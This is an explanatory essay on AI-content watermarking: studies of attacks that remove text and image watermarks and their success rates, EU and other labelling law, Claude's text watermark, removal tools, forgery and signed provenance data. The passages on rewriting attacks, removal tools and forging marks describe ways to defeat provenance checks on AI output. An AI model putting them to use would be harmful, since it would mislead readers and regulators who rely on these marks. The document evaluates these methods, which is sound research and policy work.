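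The results also depend on when the editing stops. In the later test, 36.4% of texts scored below the cut-off at some point, compared with 26.1% at the end. The higher figure is the fairer comparison with the original test, where the researchers could stop early. The later average is also lower because the test included the Adaptive scheme, which resisted most of the editing methods.

The two tests differ mainly in their findings on quality. In the original test, only a strong preference by GPT-4 counted against the attack. In the later one, any preference by a human reader did, and on average the readers rejected about 60% of the texts that had evaded the detector. For the six-token attack on the texts that started at 5.3, they approved only 5 of 20. The later texts were also several times longer, so there were more places for an edit to leave a visible mistake. The human verdicts deserve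 more weight because a cheat or a propagandist has to satisfy people. They suggest that the original attack damaged the text more than its quality scores imply.

It is unknown how much of this would hold with current models. The judges in the later test date from 2024 and early 2025, and the editors had no more than about 11 billion parameters. One of the document editors took 213 seconds per step, which ruled out very long walks. Harel-Canada and colleagues expected that cheap reasoning models might become accurate enough to sustain the attack, but no one appears to have published a repeat of their test with 2026 models as judges. A repeat would be valuable because both judging and editing have probably become much easier, and the scores above come from tools that no serious attacker would now choose.

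### Stronger attacks on the same watermarks

A watermark that survives the random walk is not necessarily robust. To call it robust, one has to know that the best available attack fails, and the random walk was never meant to be the best. Zhang and colleagues said that it is not the most efficient way to attack these schemes. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) notes that a removal rate describes one attack at one level of effort, so a fair test has to vary both. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* warns that researchers may have overestimated the robustness of existing schemes because they tested them with weak attacks. The crop-and-resize test on images was a clear case of this.

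The best evidence for text comes from Cheng, Guo and colleagues' *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks* (2025). Their attack rewrites the text while trying to keep its meaning, and needs neither the key nor the detector. They tested it on seven schemes, including KGW, Unigram and SIR, with 500 texts of about 230 tokens each. When a 70-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, 98.8% to 100% of the texts evaded detection at the default thresholds.

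An 8-billion-parameter version removed between 83.4% and 100% of watermarks at a cost of $0.88 per million tokens, although the paper's summary pairs that price with "nearly 100%". At that price, a dollar would pay for rewriting thousands of short essays.

These rates also depend on the detection threshold. When Cheng and colleagues set the detectors to flag 1% of human texts, the detectors still caught 48% of the attacked texts for SIR and about a quarter for two other schemes, even against the largest model. For the remaining four schemes, they caught between 0% and 7%.

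The 8-billion-parameter version removed the Adaptive watermark, which had held up best against the random walk, from 98.2% of 200 texts. The best random walk had removed it from 45.2% before human review. Part of this gap comes from the set-up, since the texts were shorter and the detection thresholds different. Under the same conditions as the 98.2% result, asking GPT-4o to paraphrase the text removed the watermark 61.4% of the time, and only the attack differed between these two results.

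No people checked the quality of the rewritten texts, so there is no figure comparable to the human-reviewed 10.5%. Cheng and colleagues measured how predictable the text was to a language model and how similar its sentences were to the original. They also had ChatGPT rate how well it kept the meaning, and the largest version scored 8.0 out of 10 and the 8-billion-parameter version 6.8. These scores only partly measure quality, because a rewrite can read well without keeping every fact, or the reverse. Still, errors have less chance to build up over one or two passes by a capable model than over hundreds of small edits by a weak one.

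The success of rewriting shows that these particular watermarks depend heavily on wording. It does not confirm the theorem, because the theorem also covers watermarks in the content, and this attack tries to leave the content unchanged.

The closest thing to a new test on images is *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026). Gesny and Giboulot watermarked 200 ordinary photographs using two recent neural-network schemes, Videoseal and TrustMark, and Broken-Arrows, a scheme from 2008. They found the original random-walk design "computationally intensive and inefficient" and simplified it, replacing the AI judge with a measure of how far the pixels had moved from the watermarked image. Their version removed watermarks far better with a fraction of the computation.

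The substitution changes what the experiment tests. A pixel measure counts every difference from the original as damage, so the results are evidence about removing a watermark from a picture that the attacker wants to keep. They also show how much a watermark's apparent security can depend on the choice of attack. Gesny and Giboulot ran a second attack that, like the simplified walk, had no access to the detector. It was the more effective of the two against TrustMark but had no effect on Broken-Arrows, whose watermark the simplified walk removed. Broken-Arrows was the most secure of the three watermarks if the attacker could change the image only slightly, and Videoseal was the most secure if the attacker could accept more distortion.

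## Watermarks in use and in law

Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks. Besides keeping AI text out of training data, they note, these watermarks can make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, and can trace a particular text or image to its origin. Edelman and colleagues asked only that regulation rest on "realistic assessments" of what watermarks can do.

Even a watermark that nobody could remove would be of limited help against disinformation, because whether AI made something is a poor guide to whether people can trust it. A real photograph with a false caption misleads people, and a ministry may use a chatbot to draft an accurate press release. Readers of news mostly need to know who is responsible for a piece.

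### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text these systems produce, so that software can recognise them as artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The companies may also take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

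The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, so the rule now covers both old and new systems. When a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office generally enforces the rule and can impose fines.

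Without its feasibility clause, the Act might seem to require a strong watermark, and every provider would have been in breach from the first day. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) define robustness as covering both "common alterations and adversarial attacks", but they don't require providers to use a solution that is undeveloped or technically unfeasible. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a watermark that stops every determined attacker falls under this exception, so providers must provide only as much robustness as established methods can give.

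Providers still have real obligations. Feasibility is an objective standard, so a company can't excuse a weak watermark by saying its own engineers lack the skill to do better, and it must update its marking as the technology improves. The state of the art excludes experimental research, which probably includes most of the new cryptographic codes for now. Oddly, if removal methods improve and defences don't, a provider can comply with a watermark that survives fewer attacks.

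### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how to mark content. Independent experts wrote more detailed rules in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

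The Code is based on the view that one technique is usually not enough. Images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs need both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Text that someone can copy out of a chat window can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Very short text needs neither. Providers may also keep logs of their output and compare suspect text with them, but logging alone does not satisfy the Code.

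Signatories must make their marking robust to ordinary processing, again as far as feasible. The Code's examples include cropping, rescaling, screenshots, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. The list is demanding because cropping and rescaling completely defeated one image watermark in the laboratory, and simple paraphrasing often removed even a fairly resistant text watermark. What the Code requires for text therefore depends largely on how the authorities interpret "feasible".

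The Code requires signatories to test against plausible deliberate attacks but sets no threshold for passing. Its criterion is whether the detector can identify tampering with a mark. This is reasonable for signed metadata and forged marks, but it doesn't help when someone has fully removed a watermark, because no trace of the tampering remains.

Signatories must also provide a free detector, and it must be open to the public if they may come across the content. Signatories may restrict the detector for text watermarks to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because its results are less reliable. The restriction also keeps the detector away from attackers, who could use it to check whether their edits have removed the watermark. By 2 February 2027, signatories must have a way for their watermark detectors to work together, for example through a shared service.

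Neither the Commission's chapter on marking nor the Code's rules for providers cites "Watermarks in the Sand" or any other research paper. The Code mentions only unnamed "scientific reports". Their wording fits the theorem well, but nothing in these documents indicates that the theorem influenced it.

China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require both visible labels and labels in file metadata. They also forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously, or to supply tools for doing so. The EU Code's ban on distributing removal tools binds only its signatories. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text. It calls for hidden marks that are extremely hard to remove, with a feasibility clause much like the EU's. The state legislature later moved the act's start date to 2 August 2026.

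### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed the Code in July 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, reported on 12 August that the marking had begun. But two days later, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) described the text watermark as a feature of future models, with older ones to follow over the coming months.

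By November, the support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 14 models, including the newest, Claude Fable 5.2. Four older ones, among them Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, still had incomplete support. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic has no lasting way to limit it to Europe.

The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. When several words would fit, a language model normally uses a random number to choose between them. The watermark computes that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. "Overcast" and "grey" still appear as often as they otherwise would, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a text match it. The green-word scheme instead raises the probability of some words. This difference affects text quality, but the theorem covers both kinds of scheme.

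Anthropic reports that watermarking had no effect on quality in its internal tests. It also cites Google DeepMind's test on live Gemini traffic, in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

The company acknowledges that the watermark is faint in short passages, factual text and code, where the model has little choice of words, and that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can remove it. Even without an attack, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

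Anthropic also concedes that replacing every word will remove the mark, and adds that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is fair if a person does the rewriting, but if another AI model does it, as in the attack by Cheng and colleagues, the text is still AI-generated.

Detection was in private preview in November. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations can apply for access, as can businesses that must check their own output. A positive result means Claude probably processed the text at some point, but not necessarily that Claude wrote it.

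#### Removal tools

Within days of the news, developers released tools to remove the watermark. The most popular was Watermarks Remover by Guillaume Meyer, a Paris entrepreneur who built the first version in about five hours. By 19 August more than 14,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it, according to *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

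Stars measure interest in a tool, not whether it works, and Meyer's tool comes with no guarantee that it removes the watermark. It first strips out hidden characters and metadata, but Claude's text watermark uses neither, so this step can't affect it. The tool then rewrites the text, which could well remove the watermark, since rewriting removed most watermarks in laboratory tests. The result would depend on which model does the rewriting and how much it changes.

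In August, outsiders could not check whether the tool worked. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, noted that Anthropic had not released a detector. Some early users may have been cleaning text that had no watermark, because Anthropic was still describing watermarking as a feature for future models. Researchers with access to the detector could now test the tool by comparing detection rates before and after its use and asking readers to judge the quality of the text.

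#### Google and OpenAI

Google signed the Code on 24 July. It introduced SynthID for images in 2023 and also uses it to mark text from the Gemini app and website. OpenAI marks supported images with both SynthID and signed metadata, and added SynthID for supported audio at the end of July. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI's page on content provenance did not list text as a supported format in August, though the company planned to add more types of content. At that time, a student could avoid a text watermark by switching chatbots, which takes less effort than any attack in the research literature.

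### What a detector's result can prove

A missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text. The user may have removed the watermark, used a model that doesn't add one, or used a model whose key the detector doesn't have. For example, Claude's detector cannot recognise text from Gemini.

Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays and AI wrote 400 of them. Of these, 300 students pasted the text in unchanged, and the detector catches 285. The other 100 ran a removal tool first, and the detector catches 5. If the detector never flags a human essay, 710 essays pass, and 110 of those are by AI. An essay that passes is about 15% likely to be AI-written, compared with 40% before the test. Almost all of that drop comes from catching students who pasted the text in unchanged, since 95 of the 100 who used the removal tool still pass.

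#### Forged watermarks

Forging a watermark is a separate problem from removing one, and the theorem covers only removal. A forger might want a politician's genuine statement to test as AI-generated, or might want to blame Claude for a hateful text. One simple method is to have Claude reword the genuine statement, which gives the new version a real watermark, and then present that version as the original. Another is to reverse the meaning of a watermarked answer by inserting "not".

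A low false positive rate does not prevent forgery, because it covers only text made without the key, and the forger uses a model that generates text with the key. Robustness can make forgery easier, because a watermark that is still detectable after ten words are changed can remain in the text when those changes reverse its meaning. Developers can reduce this risk by making the detector sensitive to small edits, but this also makes the watermark easier to remove.

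#### Signed provenance data

Signed provenance data has the opposite strengths. Under an open standard called C2PA, a camera, editing program or AI system computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. Forging the signature requires the private key, but removing it takes only a screenshot or a conversion to another format. Claude attaches this data to the image files it produces, and Anthropic offers a free public tool for checking it.

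This makes signatures most useful to people who want others to recognise their work. Adobe, the BBC and several camera manufacturers have adopted the standard, as Stanciuc notes. A propagandist can remove a broadcaster's signature but can't forge it, so if a broadcaster signs all its videos, an unsigned clip with its logo deserves suspicion, whether or not AI made it. A signature doesn't show that the video is true, and it helps only if platforms keep the data and viewers look at it.

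### Whether removable marks are worth requiring

Critics argue that watermarking burdens the wrong people. Meyer supports content attribution but objects that a watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing", regardless of whether Claude wrote a text or only helped edit it. Stan similarly notes that Anthropic marks grammar corrections, which the Act exempts.

Translation is probably a better example than proofreading, because a corrected email is almost entirely the sender's own words and may contain too few of Claude's for the watermark to be detected. The European Commission lists AI translations of text among the exempt forms of editing, but Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the watermark is at full strength. A school that treats the detector as a test of honesty could punish a student who wrote an essay in Polish and had Claude translate it, while passing a classmate who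 had Claude write the whole essay and then ran a removal tool.

The other danger is that people who get used to seeing labels on AI content may trust whatever has no label, which would help those who remove the watermarks.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, is among the supporters who appeal to the public's interest in knowing. She argues in a statement reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026) that Europeans have a right to know when AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read. According to Anthropic, a watermark barely affects speed, adds nothing to the price and contains no information about the user. Most people will leave it in place, so platforms and researchers can recognise much ordinary AI text they would otherwise miss.

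Supporters also say that watermarks make deception harder. This argument is weaker for text, because automatic rewriting costs almost nothing per essay. The deceiver still has to know about the watermark, find a tool and check that the rewritten text reads well. That will stop some students, but is unlikely to stop an organised propaganda operation.

The case for requiring watermarks therefore rests mainly on detecting unaltered output, and its strength depends on how much AI text still carries a mark when people read it. Organisations with access to the detectors could measure this share on websites and in classrooms. They could also measure how often a flagged text is a translation or an edit of someone's own work, which would show how much watermarking burdens honest users.
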